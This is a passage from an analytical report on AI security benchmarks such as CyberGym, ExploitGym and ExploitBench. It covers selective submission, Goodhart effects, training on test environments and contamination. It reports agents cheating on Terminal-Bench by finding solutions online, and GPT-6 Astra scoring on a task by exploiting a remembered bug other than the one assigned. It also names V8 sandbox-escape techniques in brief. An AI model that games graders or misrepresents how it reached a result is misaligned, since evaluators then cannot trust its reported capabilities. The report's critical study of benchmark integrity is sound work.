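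Larger differences can still matter. MDASH failed 174 tasks in May, and AESIR failed about 45 in August, roughly a quarter as many. If the two had worked under the same rules and every task were sound, a user would surely notice the difference. High scores can also be useful when only one thing changes between runs. NSFOCUS ran its system with GLM-5.2 and then with the newer GLM-5.3, using the same tasks and workflow. The score rose by 1.39 points, or about 21 tasks, which is more than a fifth of the earlier failures.

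By August, though, CyberGym had lost most of its value for comparing the strongest models. Its best single-model score had risen by only 1.4 points since April, while the best ExploitGym score rose from 17.5% in May to 42.4% in September.

CyberGym has harder settings that companies could report, such as Level 0, where the agent gets the source code but no description of the bug. The official leaderboard ranks only Level 1, which includes the description, so a company that wants a place on it has little reason to publish a Level 0 result. The Berkeley group has also released CyberGym-E2E, with 920 tasks from 139 projects, in which an agent must find a bug, trigger it and write a patch.

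Other organisations run their own tests. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) keeps its tasks private and covers finding and patching bugs. On 5 November a model called Wonder led with 80.36%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86%. Wonder cost $3.66 per test, nearly three times GPT-6 Sol's $1.34. In Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, Gemini 4 Argon comes first with 77.2%. Wiz belongs to Google, which makes Gemini. The ranking may still be right, but a buyer comparing Gemini with Claude would want someone else to confirm it.

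### Results that nobody sees

A leaderboard shows only the results that people choose to submit. Since CyberGym's entrants run the test themselves, a company could try 20 versions of its system, submit the best and never mention the other 19. If the versions were equally good and their totals had a standard deviation of about five tasks, the best would beat the average by about nine tasks through luck alone. Nine more tasks would have lifted DoGNAVY from sixth place to third.

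There is no direct evidence that CyberGym's entrants have hidden failed runs in this way, but the leaderboard couldn't show it if they had. Choosing a flattering measure is easier to document, because Microsoft published the lower scores alongside the 96%. Announcements are selective too, since companies have little reason to publicise a low ranking. Microsoft, TrendAI and NSFOCUS each announced a first place. Someone who follows only the announcements will probably overestimate how well security products do on the benchmark.

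Another leaderboard, Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents use a command line, has had to deal with outright cheating. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* responds to submissions in which agents cheated, most often by finding solutions on the internet. Terminal-Bench's team plans to have an AI judge read every successful attempt in a submission. The team also counts it as cheating if a submitter changes the benchmark to help their agent or gives the agent information about particular tasks.

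A judge of this kind would catch some misconduct within a submission, but not the omission of weaker runs. To catch that, the organisers would have to run the system themselves or require entrants to register each full run before starting it. If CyberGym adopted Terminal-Bench's ban on task-specific information, its organisers would also have to decide whether AESIR may carry inputs from one benchmark task to the next. A security team would want a tool that remembers earlier work on the same software, but that memory gives an unfair advantage in a test meant to compare reasoning about unfamiliar bugs.

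### The laboratories' part in making the tests

Seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models the benchmark ranks. According to a footnote in the paper, the academic authors developed the design and methods, while the industry partners gave feedback on the design and helped with access to their models and some of the experiments. Berkeley RDI (2026), the Berkeley institute that led the project, similarly describes the companies as giving "support".

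The academics needed some of this help because OpenAI's default filters would have kept GPT-5.5's score at zero. The companies' security researchers also know a great deal about exploitation. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, for example, had already worked on AutoAdvExBench, another benchmark for AI agents.

A company could steer the design towards its own strengths or prepare for the tasks before its competitors see them. The results show no simple pattern of favouritism. Google had three authors, more than either of the other companies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 12 tasks. Anthropic's own run of Mythos Preview, with its extra instructions, is a more specific concern. Anthropic's models also helped to make some of the tasks. When a known bug came without a crash input, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write one, then checked it by hand. Every agent received the same input, so any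 advantage to Claude models was probably small.

The benchmark's creators also benefit when large developers report scores on it, because this makes the benchmark more influential. In June 2026, Berkeley RDI wrote in its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that it was "excited to highlight" GPT-5.5-Cyber and its progress on CyberGym.

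## What training and selection do to a score

A leaderboard gives developers a reason to raise their scores. Besides improving the harness, they can train the model on tasks like those in the benchmark, or test many versions and keep the one that scores highest. Either method can produce a model that is better at attacking software, but the score can also rise only because the model got better at that particular test or because the chosen version scored well by chance.

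### The parts of a score

A simple model treats a score as a sum:

score = general exploitation skill + skill specific to the benchmark + chance

General skill is whatever would also help an agent attack other software, such as knowing how to turn a small memory leak into control of a program. Benchmark-specific skill raises the score on one test but has little use elsewhere. In ExploitBench, for instance, an agent benefits from practice at calling the grader's checking functions, which no real browser has. Chance is the variation in scores between runs.

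Suppose two models both score 50%. One owes 40 points to general skill, 8 to benchmark-specific skill and 2 to luck. The other owes 25 to general skill and 26 to benchmark-specific skill, and lost a point to bad luck. On an equally hard benchmark with an unfamiliar format, they would score roughly 40% and 25%, but nothing in the original scores reveals the difference. (Real skills don't add up this neatly. A brilliant attacker that can't operate the harness scores zero.)

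*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly treats a score as a combination of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The bias includes contamination and tuning to the benchmark. Halving the benchmark's validity quadruples the variance of the noise. For exploitation tests, the bias is probably the worse problem, because testers can average out noise by repeating the runs, but a model tuned to the test will score well on every run.

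### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four can affect exploitation tests.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when a score correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the highest score also selects for whatever else raises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A developer who picks the top scorer of 20 models on ExploitBench will probably get a capable attacker, but luck and knowledge of V8 will probably have contributed more to its score than to a typical model's.

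In the **extremal** variant of Goodhart's law, the correlation between score and capability holds over the ordinary range of scores but fails at the extremes. When the best agents could reproduce only a fifth of CyberGym's bugs, a higher score plausibly meant a more capable agent. A score near the top, such as TrendAI's 97%, may partly reflect a fuzzer and stored inputs. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

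In the **causal** case, the score and the goal rise together because a third factor raises both. Models that are good at programming tend to be good at crashing software and at exploiting it. Training a model to write valid input files for fuzzers would increase the number of crashes it can cause, but might not improve its exploits.

**Adversarial** gaming happens when someone games the measure for an aim the benchmark's designers don't share. For example, CyberGym's grader accepts some crashes from the wrong bug, and a vendor that wants first place could tune its system to that weakness.

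Over-optimising a score can become useless for the true goal, or even harmful to it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. It proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the score and the goal (the tail of the discrepancy).

If each benchmark-specific trick adds only a point or two, the highest-scoring models will still mostly be the most capable attackers. But a developer who searches hard enough for high scores will tend to find a loophole that can lift a weak model to 100%, if one exists. Closing one large loophole may therefore protect a benchmark better than removing many small advantages.

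### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them to track its progress. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 40% and their errors are independent. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 41), or about 7.7 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the highest-scoring checkpoint would score about 52%. On ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the standard deviation is only 1.6 points, and the highest-scoring checkpoint would score about 42.5%.

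| Equally good checkpoints | Average best score on 41 tasks | Average best score on 898 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 40.9% |
| 10 | 52% | 42.5% |
| 100 | 59% | 44.1% |

Real checkpoints would show a smaller effect because they all attempt the same tasks. Part of the 7.7 points comes from luck in which tasks the benchmark contains, but an easy set of tasks raises every checkpoint's score together, so that luck can't make one checkpoint stand out from the others.

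Suppose every checkpoint solves the same 12 of the 41 tasks, fails the same 20, and has an even chance on each of the other nine. The average score is still 40%, but the best of ten checkpoints would now score about 46% instead of 52%. Checkpoints from one training run are also closely related, so they probably succeed and fail on many of the same tasks.

Real checkpoints also differ in skill, so the highest score usually belongs to one of the better ones. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart may be the easiest variant to correct for, by using Bayes' rule. If the checkpoints' true success rates have a standard deviation of four points, and luck adds noise with the same standard deviation, about half of the top checkpoint's lead over the average should be real. A checkpoint that scored eight points above the average would, on average, be about four points better than it.

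A simpler remedy is to test the winning checkpoint again and publish the second score. Ideally the second test uses different bugs, because the checkpoint may be unusually good at the V8 features that the original 41 involve, and it would keep that advantage in a rerun.

*SelfOp* (2026) keeps this separation. It leaves the model unchanged and tunes only the written instructions the agent receives, using 224 CyberGym tasks for tuning, 40 for validation and 80 for the final test. A fixed rule can also prevent researchers from picking favourable runs. Lee and Brumley had five runs per bug for each of the four Anthropic models, and based their published results on the three with the lowest identification numbers.

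The same bias can enter through ordinary development work. A team that checks its CyberGym score after every change will tend to keep the changes that raised it, even if no benchmark task appears in the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting, because information about the benchmark leaks into the developers' decisions.

### Benchmarks as training environments

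In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earned a reward. This requires scoring huge numbers of attempts. Exploitation tasks suit the method because a program can check whether an attempt crashed the target or captured the flag. The software that runs a benchmark can therefore also serve as a training environment.

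Training tasks have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training in which the model makes 16 attempts at each task and learns from the differences between good and bad attempts. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the training system discards all 16 because there is nothing to compare. Xiaomi's previous model solved 0.2% of ExploitGym, so training a model that weak directly on it would have taught the model very little.

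Xiaomi trained on crash reproduction instead, partly because OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. Rewarding partial progress also gets around the problem. In ExploitBench, an agent that can't yet run code in V8 can still earn a reward for reading memory.

Lee and Brumley recommend using exactly the same environment code for training and testing, and they withhold none of their 41 bugs from training. They advise against training with the coaching messages on, because a model could learn to rely on them. Bugcrowd, where Brumley also works, builds reinforcement learning environments for what it describes as some of the leading AI labs. In its announcement of ExploitBench, Bugcrowd says that the benchmark shows the ladder and that the company "builds the curriculum to climb it". Its environments teach models to find vulnerabilities, trigger them, take control of programs, patch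 flaws and check new code for them.

Developers have reasonable grounds for training models in a benchmark's own environment. Models learn security work by practising on real software, and defenders need models that can do it. If the training environment differs trivially from the test, such as in command format, a capable model may fail for reasons unrelated to exploitation. A grader that Lee and Brumley hardened against cheating should also be a safer source of rewards than one a developer builds quickly.

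However, these arguments justify sharing the code but not the bugs. If a developer trains on the 41 bugs, its ExploitBench score mainly shows that the training worked on those bugs, and is much weaker evidence of how the model would do on the next V8 bug. Lee and Brumley could keep the code the same and reserve some bugs for testing. Reserving half would leave only about 20 test tasks, but they could add newly disclosed V8 bugs.

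Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in selling training environments for the skills that its employee's benchmark measures. In its announcement, the company says the environments use real open-source vulnerabilities, but not whether these include any of the 41 in the benchmark. Even environments with entirely different bugs could teach a model how a particular grader scores its work.

### Signs of overfitting and of learning

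A model's score on the tasks it trained on can't show what it learned. Evaluators learn more by testing it both before and after training, using tests that are progressively less similar to those tasks.

| What the model gained | Tasks used in training | New tasks of the same kind | Different targets, goals or harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Much better | No better | No better |
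| Skill specific to the benchmark | Better | Better | Little or no better |
| General exploitation skill | Better | Better | Better |

Memorising answers is overfitting in the strict sense. A model that improves on new tasks of the same kind has really learned something, but what it learned may be narrow. Most published experiments can rule out simple memorisation, but far fewer can show whether a new skill carries over to different targets or goals.

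### Training on competition puzzles

In two experiments, researchers trained open models to solve capture-the-flag puzzles. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 published solutions. Instead of running the puzzles, they had one language model play a competitor while another imitated the computer's responses, and they fine-tuned models on 9,464 of the resulting records. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same researchers used 658 working puzzles and kept 486 records of successful attempts.

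Both experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on three sets of puzzles.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF (192) | Cybench (40) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| After CTF-Dojo | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 31.9% |

Cyber-Zero excluded the competitions used in the tests from its data, and CTF-Dojo removed three overlapping puzzles, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the gains. But the tests were still competition puzzles, and the harness closely matched the training records, so the results are weak evidence about performance on real software. Only 42 of the 323 test puzzles involve exploiting compiled programs, so the model could have improved a lot at cryptography and other subjects without becoming much better at memory attacks.

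CTF-Dojo also varied details such as file paths, port numbers and flags each time an agent attempted a puzzle. The paper argues that this prevents overfitting, and reports that another model, Qwen3-Coder, solved 211 puzzles with the variation and 169 without it. But Qwen3-Coder was only producing training records in this comparison, not learning from them. The result shows that variation helps to collect more solutions, partly because a new setup can get around a broken one. Showing that it prevents overfitting would require training one model on varied puzzles and another on fixed ones.

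*Cyber-Zero* also reports that training on software repair did not carry over to hacking. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model with such training, solved none of the puzzles, and the researchers found that it was failing to follow basic instructions. After training on the hacking records, it solved 16.7%, almost the same as the 16.8% for a similar-sized Qwen2.5 model without the software training. The original score of zero was therefore probably due more to an unfamiliar format than to a lack of ability. This result also supports Lee and Brumley's concern about mismatches between training and testing.

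### Training on flaws in real software

*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more directly, although it measured patching, not exploitation. The researchers inserted 1,034 vulnerabilities into 80 real C and C++ projects, had a stronger "teacher" model patch them, and trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on the teacher's successful attempts. The first test, SEC-bench, covers C and C++ flaws, and the researchers deliberately matched the training tasks to its format. The second test, PatchEval, uses Go, JavaScript and Python, none of which appeared in the training data.

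| Gemma 4 model, with GPT-5.4-mini as teacher | SEC-bench, before and after | PatchEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| E4B (smallest) | 6.0% → 9.3% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| 12B | 8.7% → 16.7% | 3.9% → 12.8% |
| 31B | 58.0% → 72.7% | 12.2% → 14.8% |

The two smaller models gained at least as many points on PatchEval's unfamiliar languages as on the matched test, which is good evidence that they learned something general. The largest model gained 14.7 points on the matched test but only 2.6 on PatchEval. Those 2.6 points are about six of PatchEval's 230 tasks and could be partly luck. PatchEval is also much harder for this model, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but the result looks more like benchmark-specific learning.

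The 12B model seems to have learned good working habits. Before training, it tested its code changes on only 20.7% of the SEC-bench tasks. After training, it did so on 82.7%, but its success rate on the tasks where it tested its changes stayed about the same. Testing changes helps in any programming language, which may explain why the gain transferred so well. The 31B model already tested its changes on nearly every task, so its gain had to come from writing better patches.

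A model can also score higher after training yet fail tasks it solved before. The smallest model solved nine SEC-bench tasks before training and 14 afterwards, but the 14 included none of the original nine.

*Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model, called a planner, to suggest strategies to the agent doing the work. It trained the planner on 260 CyberGym tasks and tested it on 200 others. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the system solved 169 of the 200, or 84.5%.

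Most of this high score came from repeated attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 47 tasks in one attempt of up to 15 minutes and 126 with eight independent attempts. It solved 154 when it could use feedback from earlier attempts to revise its approach, and the trained planner then added 15 more. The planner also helped two other agents, GPT-5.4 mini and GLM 5.1, so its advice wasn't specific to one model. But all the test tasks came from CyberGym, and many probably came from the same software projects as the training tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the planner's training transfers to new tasks of the same kind, but not whether it would help an agent write exploits.

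### From crashes to exploits

Xiaomi's results are the most relevant to exploitation benchmarks. Cyber tasks made up about 4% of the reinforcement learning for its MiMo-V2.6 models, and in all of them the model had to reproduce a crash. Xiaomi then tested the models on crash reproduction and on exploitation.

| Test | What it requires | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
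| CyberGym | Reproducing a crash | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Reproducing complex bugs from reports | 17.7% | 47.5% | 66.3% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards code execution in V8 | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym | Code execution | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% |

Flash, the smaller of the new models, scores slightly higher than Pro on CyberGym, but Pro solves about three times as many tasks on ExploitGym. Both models trained on the same kinds of tasks and became excellent at reproducing crashes, so CyberGym no longer shows the large difference in their ability to exploit bugs. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, lower than Flash, but solved 17.5% of ExploitGym. Someone who judged Flash by its CyberGym score would greatly overestimate its ability to write exploits, while Pro's ExploitGym score is about what one might expect from Mythos Preview's results.

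Xiaomi's CyberGym scores are not comparable with the public leaderboard because its researchers corrected some environments they considered flawed. They made the corrections with the method they had used to build their training tasks. In those tasks, the description names the exact error type and the function where the crash must happen, and the agent gets the compiled program, which CyberGym normally withholds. The grader accepts an input only if the crash matches both the error type and the location. This is a sensible way to avoid rewarding crashes from the wrong bug, but the corrections also made the test more like the training, which could have raised the score without any improvement in general skill.

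CyberGym's bugs also come from OSS-Fuzz, as do Xiaomi's training bugs. If some bugs were in both sets, part of the 94–95% could be memorisation. Xiaomi says it has released its training environments, so outsiders may be able to compare the two sets.

The rise on ExploitGym is more encouraging because the cyber training tasks did not include exploitation, so some of what the models learned evidently carried over to writing exploits. It isn't clear how much of that came from practising on crashes, since 68% of the training tasks were programming tasks and the new models also differed from the old one in other ways. Xiaomi could find out by training a copy of the model without the cyber tasks, which made up 4% of the training tasks, and comparing the two on ExploitGym.

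Xiaomi did test whether programming skills carried over to unfamiliar harnesses, by training a model in four simple harnesses and testing it in three others, including Codex and Claude Code. The average success rate in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed. If the model had mainly learned the quirks of its training harnesses, the gap would have widened. The same test would be just as useful for exploitation.

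### What the leading developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published enough to show how much of their models' exploitation scores comes from benchmark-specific training. To work this out, an outsider would need to know which hacking tasks a model trained on and how it scored just before and just after that training. Those scores would need to cover familiar bugs, new bugs and a different kind of benchmark, all with the same harness and limits.

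GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with extra security training, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym. *MiMo-V2.6* lists the general version, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 30.3%. On ExploitBench, Sol scored higher than Cyber at the 300-turn limit. The extra training therefore seems to have done little for either score, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not aim it narrowly at these benchmarks. But Sol may already have been trained on many hacking tasks, and the two ExploitGym scores may come from different settings.

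GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on OpenAI's own set of 20 newer V8 bugs. Training on ExploitBench could explain the gap, but the newer bugs could also be harder, or the model could have been exposed to published exploits for the older ones.

Outsiders can also look for statistical signs of tuning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' general capabilities from their scores on many benchmarks. It checks whether models look stronger on benchmarks whose results frontier developers have publicised than on the rest, and finds no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report scores selectively. This is evidence against the view that all benchmark scores are badly inflated. But the analysis predates ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and it would miss tuning that raised scores on both groups of benchmarks equally.

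Better evidence could come from environments that a program generates. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains a small model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. It repeats each test under a fixed budget and uses generated environments designed to keep test details from leaking into training, so a model can't succeed by remembering a password or a file path. A developer could do something similar for memory attacks by inserting new flaws into real programs, as CyberForge does, and keeping some projects entirely out of the training data. The developer would still have to show that the inserted flaws are exploitable, which is much harder than showing that they cause a crash.

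## When the model already knows the answer

Most exploitation benchmarks use real bugs that were public before anyone tested a model on them, so a model's training data may have included them. ExploitGym blocked most of the internet to stop agents from looking up answers during a run, but this doesn't stop a model from using what it memorised in training.

### What a model could have read

A fixed bug often leaves a long public record. Someone files a report, perhaps attaching an input that crashes the program. The patch shows which lines were wrong and may come with a test that triggers the bug, so that programmers notice if it returns. Researchers may later publish the exploit itself or a write-up of how they exploited the bug.

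Remembering material about a vulnerability spoils a task only if it does work the task leaves to the agent. ExploitGym gives the agent a crash input and ExploitBench gives it the patch, so the agent gains nothing by remembering what it has been given. In these two benchmarks, a write-up or a working exploit is most likely to give the answer away. In CyberGym, the agent has to produce the crash input itself, so remembering one would give it the answer.

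Most of CyberGym's answers are public, but not in a form a language model can easily learn. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of the 1,507 bugs from ARVO, an open collection that includes the inputs that trigger the bugs. Some of these inputs are larger than a megabyte, and a model trained mostly on text probably can't reproduce a binary file of that size, though it might have memorised the shortest ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55% of the tasks whose known input was under ten bytes, but less than 15% of those with inputs of 100 bytes or more. This doesn't show that it had memorised any of them, because short inputs are also easier to work out.

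### Remembered exploits and remembered techniques

A model can solve a benchmark task by recalling an exploit that someone wrote for the same bug. This inflates its score, since that exploit will be of little use against other bugs.

Recalling a technique is different from recalling an answer. In ExploitGym, some agents escaped V8's sandbox by corrupting the tables that WebAssembly code uses to call functions, or the bytecode that V8 generates for regular expressions. Researchers had already published both methods, and either can work with many different bugs. Human experts learn such methods from the same write-ups, and knowing them is a large part of what people mean by exploitation skill.

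OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Astra was assigned CVE-2023-6702 in ExploitBench, it ran code by exploiting a different bug that it remembered, CVE-2024-0517. Astra could therefore earn full marks on a task even if it had failed to exploit the assigned flaw.

A single remembered flaw could also raise the score on several tasks, because an exploit for it may work, with some adjustment, on every build that contains the flaw. OpenAI accepts that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's 100%, but gives only this one example. The size of the effect depends on how many of the 41 tasks Astra solved in this way. (The example also shows that at least one bug is older than the benchmark's description suggests. Lee and Brumley describe all 41 as reported no earlier than 2024, but this one has a 2023 identifier. Older bugs have had more time to attract write-ups.)

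### Two defences against memorisation

Lee and Brumley acknowledge that write-ups of their bugs exist and that they have not ruled out memorisation. They claim that the grader does not reward it, because exploits with pasted addresses fail its random challenges.

That claim is too strong, because the random challenges are good evidence that an exploit works but not that the model devised it. A published exploit for a modern browser seldom relies on a hard-coded address, since ASLR would break it the next time the browser started. It usually contains code that leaks an address, works out the others from it and then overwrites something useful. A model that remembered this code could adapt it to the functions that the grader calls and pass all three rounds. It would also have to change the last step to rename a thread, but that is a small job compared with the rest.

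The transcripts are better evidence. Lee and Brumley found that agents that reliably built primitives inside the sandbox read the patch, identified the affected type or assumption, and worked from there instead of copying a known crash input. This makes simple copying less likely. But the finding covers only primitives inside the sandbox, which several models achieved, not the complete exploits that only Claude Mythos Preview produced in quantity.

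Wang and colleagues defend ExploitGym on the grounds that complete solutions are "not broadly available". This is plausible for the tasks on ordinary programs. Fuzzers found most of those bugs and maintainers fixed them, so few people had a reason to write an exploit.

It is much less convincing for the kernel tasks from kernelCTF. Wang and colleagues explain in an appendix that each kernelCTF entry comes with a working exploit and a detailed write-up. The programme also supplies the kernel image that researchers attacked, so a remembered exploit could work with few changes if ExploitGym's agents attack the same image. Comparing success on these tasks with success on the other kernel tasks, which come from a fuzzer, would not show whether models were relying on memory. Models should do better on the kernelCTF bugs even without remembering them, because those bugs are known to be exploitable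 and some of the others may not be.

ExploitGym's judges are also supposed to reject copies of public exploits. A judge can see whether the agent named its source, but if the agent wrote the exploit from memory without saying so, the transcript may look much like original work unless the judge knows the same exploit.

At least one success can't be explained by the model having seen the bug described before its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. GPT-5.4 turned a V8 flaw from a harmless error into code execution, and that flaw was reported in October 2025, after the model's cutoff. GPT-5.4 may well have learned the techniques in training, but it had to apply them to a new bug.

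### Comparing older and newer bugs

If a model benefits from memory, it should do better on bugs disclosed before its cutoff than on later ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on CyberGym, which includes 139 recent bugs they added partly for this purpose.

| Model | Solved, disclosed before cutoff | Solved, disclosed after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
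| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer bugs, and none of the differences is statistically significant. If each model had done equally well on older and newer bugs, the four would have solved about 36 newer bugs in total, but they solved 32. Contamination was therefore probably not the main source of these scores.

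But the test could easily have missed a smaller effect, because the models solved so few of the newer bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had to solve four or fewer of its 88 newer bugs for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Equal performance would have meant solving about ten. Even if memory had doubled its score on the older bugs, the test would more likely than not have missed the effect. GPT-4.1's success rate was 42% lower on the newer bugs, which could be chance or a real effect.

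A second result is some evidence against contamination. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 without the descriptions, when remembering a bug should help a great deal. It solved 3.5% of the whole benchmark and 3.5% of the newer bugs (five of 142).

We can't infer much about current models from this evidence. Wang and colleagues also cited the low success rates as a sign that models had not memorised the answers, but the best systems now score above 90%. Researchers also can't use CyberGym to repeat the comparison on models with a training cutoff after April 2025, because its newest bug dates from that month.

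Comparisons by date have two more weaknesses. Cutoffs are imprecise, because a patch can be public weeks before anyone discloses the bug, and a developer may use newer material in later stages of training. Newer bugs may also be harder, which would produce the same drop in scores after the cutoff as contamination. Testing two models with different cutoffs on the same bugs can separate difficulty from contamination. Harder bugs should lower both models' scores, so if the newer model's lead is unusually large on bugs disclosed between the two cutoffs, memory is a likely reason.

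### The June to August 2026 set

OpenAI built its set of 20 newer V8 bugs, on which Astra scored 39%, to avoid contamination. All are high-severity bugs disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's cutoff, and they span 13 stable Chrome releases.

This 39% and the 78% listed for Claude Fable 5 on ExploitBench come from different sets of bugs, so they don't show that Fable 5 is twice as good at exploiting V8. On the original 41 bugs, Astra scored 100%.

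The sources of the two figures also differ in quality. The 39% comes from OpenAI's launch announcement. LLM Stats classed the 78% as self-reported in June 2026, which suggests that it came from Anthropic. OpenAI's comparison table doesn't confirm the 78%, because it has no Fable 5 score for either set, though it lists Claude Opus 5 at 70% on the original set.

It is unclear what the 78% measures. LLM Stats describes it as the share of challenges in which the model "captures the target", which would mean 32 of the 41 bugs. But the site labels it "Cap%", and OpenAI uses a similar name, Cap Percent, for the average share of the 16 steps achieved, counting a step if any of five attempts achieved it. Epoch AI averages over separate attempts, which would give a lower figure than OpenAI's method for the same runs unless every attempt got equally far.

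A better comparison uses the two models that OpenAI ran on both sets. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original benchmark to 39% on the new set, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with looser limits. These drops don't by themselves show that the models had memorised much of the original benchmark, because the new set differs from it in several other ways.

The new tasks include attacks on official Chrome releases for Linux, while the original set uses V8 in a bare shell. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 bugs may not allow code execution, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. In the new tasks, OpenAI instructs the agent to exploit the specified bug. If OpenAI enforces this, the agent would get no credit for using a remembered flaw of the kind that helped Astra on the original set.

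The scoring probably differs too. OpenAI describes the new results as code-execution rates, which suggests that partial progress earns no credit. The score can't be a simple count of bugs, since 39% of 20 is 7.8, but it may be an average over repeated attempts. If so, combining five attempts, as on the original set, could give a score anywhere from 39% to 92%, depending on how evenly Astra's chances of success are spread over the bugs.

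With only 20 bugs, chance also affects the result. If they were a random sample of recent V8 bugs, Astra's true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

The 61-point drop therefore doesn't measure contamination. OpenAI could get a much better measure by allowing the same number of attempts on both sets and giving credit only for running code through the assigned bug. Harder bugs might still account for some of the remaining gap, but differences in scoring would not.

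### Tasks that nobody has published

Test designers can also use flaws or programs that have never been public. SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 privately written programs. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. In FrontierCyber, models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws or set route to success, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra for OpenAI. Some FrontierCyber tasks may still involve known flaws, which a model could remember.

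| Test | Why answers should be unfamiliar | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | Bugs disclosed after Astra's cutoff | 5.5% (11.5% with looser limits) | 39% |
| Sandbox Bench | 21 of 22 flaws are zero-days | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Privately written programs | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierCyber | Real targets, no set route | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

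Astra is well ahead of Sol on all four, so its lead on the original ExploitBench can't be due only to better memory of old bugs. Contamination is a bigger problem for its absolute score. Astra got a perfect result on public bugs but failed on more than half of the targets in Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber.

### The costs of secrecy and renewal

Outsiders can't check a secret test for grading errors as they can a public one. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding bugs in JavaScript engines, was not good enough at identifying which flaw an input had triggered. It improved the grading and told the maintainer. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily do the same for the June to August set or Sandbox Bench.

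A developer can also see any test it keeps private, so OpenAI's staff could tune later models against the June to August set, even without meaning to. Rivals can't run the set, and OpenAI's table gives results only for its own two models. An outside body that held the tasks could test every developer's models, but it would have to trust each company not to keep copies of the tasks that pass through its servers.

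Renewing a benchmark's tasks makes progress harder to follow, because each new set may be harder or easier than the last. Difficulty is also hard to judge in advance. Irregular reports that Astra solved 39% of the FrontierCyber challenges rated Hard but only 30% of those rated Medium. One remedy is to run some older models on every new set, as OpenAI did with Sol. Irregular likewise compared Sol and Astra on the same snapshot of its benchmark. Even a modest revision can affect comparisons. OpenAI's September results for ExploitGym, for example, come from an updated version with 869 tasks instead of 898.

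Private and newly collected sets also tend to be small. SRE-Bench has 262 program files, but these are versions of only 19 programs, about 14 of each, so its results are less certain than results from 262 separate programs would be. If suitable V8 bugs kept appearing at 20 every three months, a new set as large as ExploitBench would take about six months to collect, and by then a new model's training data might include text about the earliest bugs.

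Fresh tasks don't stay useful for long. The June to August set works as a contamination check only for models whose training data ends before those bugs became public. A test can also become too easy without contamination. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model. ExploitBench filled that gap in May, but Astra scored 100% on it less than four months later. SRE-Bench should contain nothing a model could have memorised, yet Astra solved 99.2% of it within four attempts in the first result OpenAI reported for the model.

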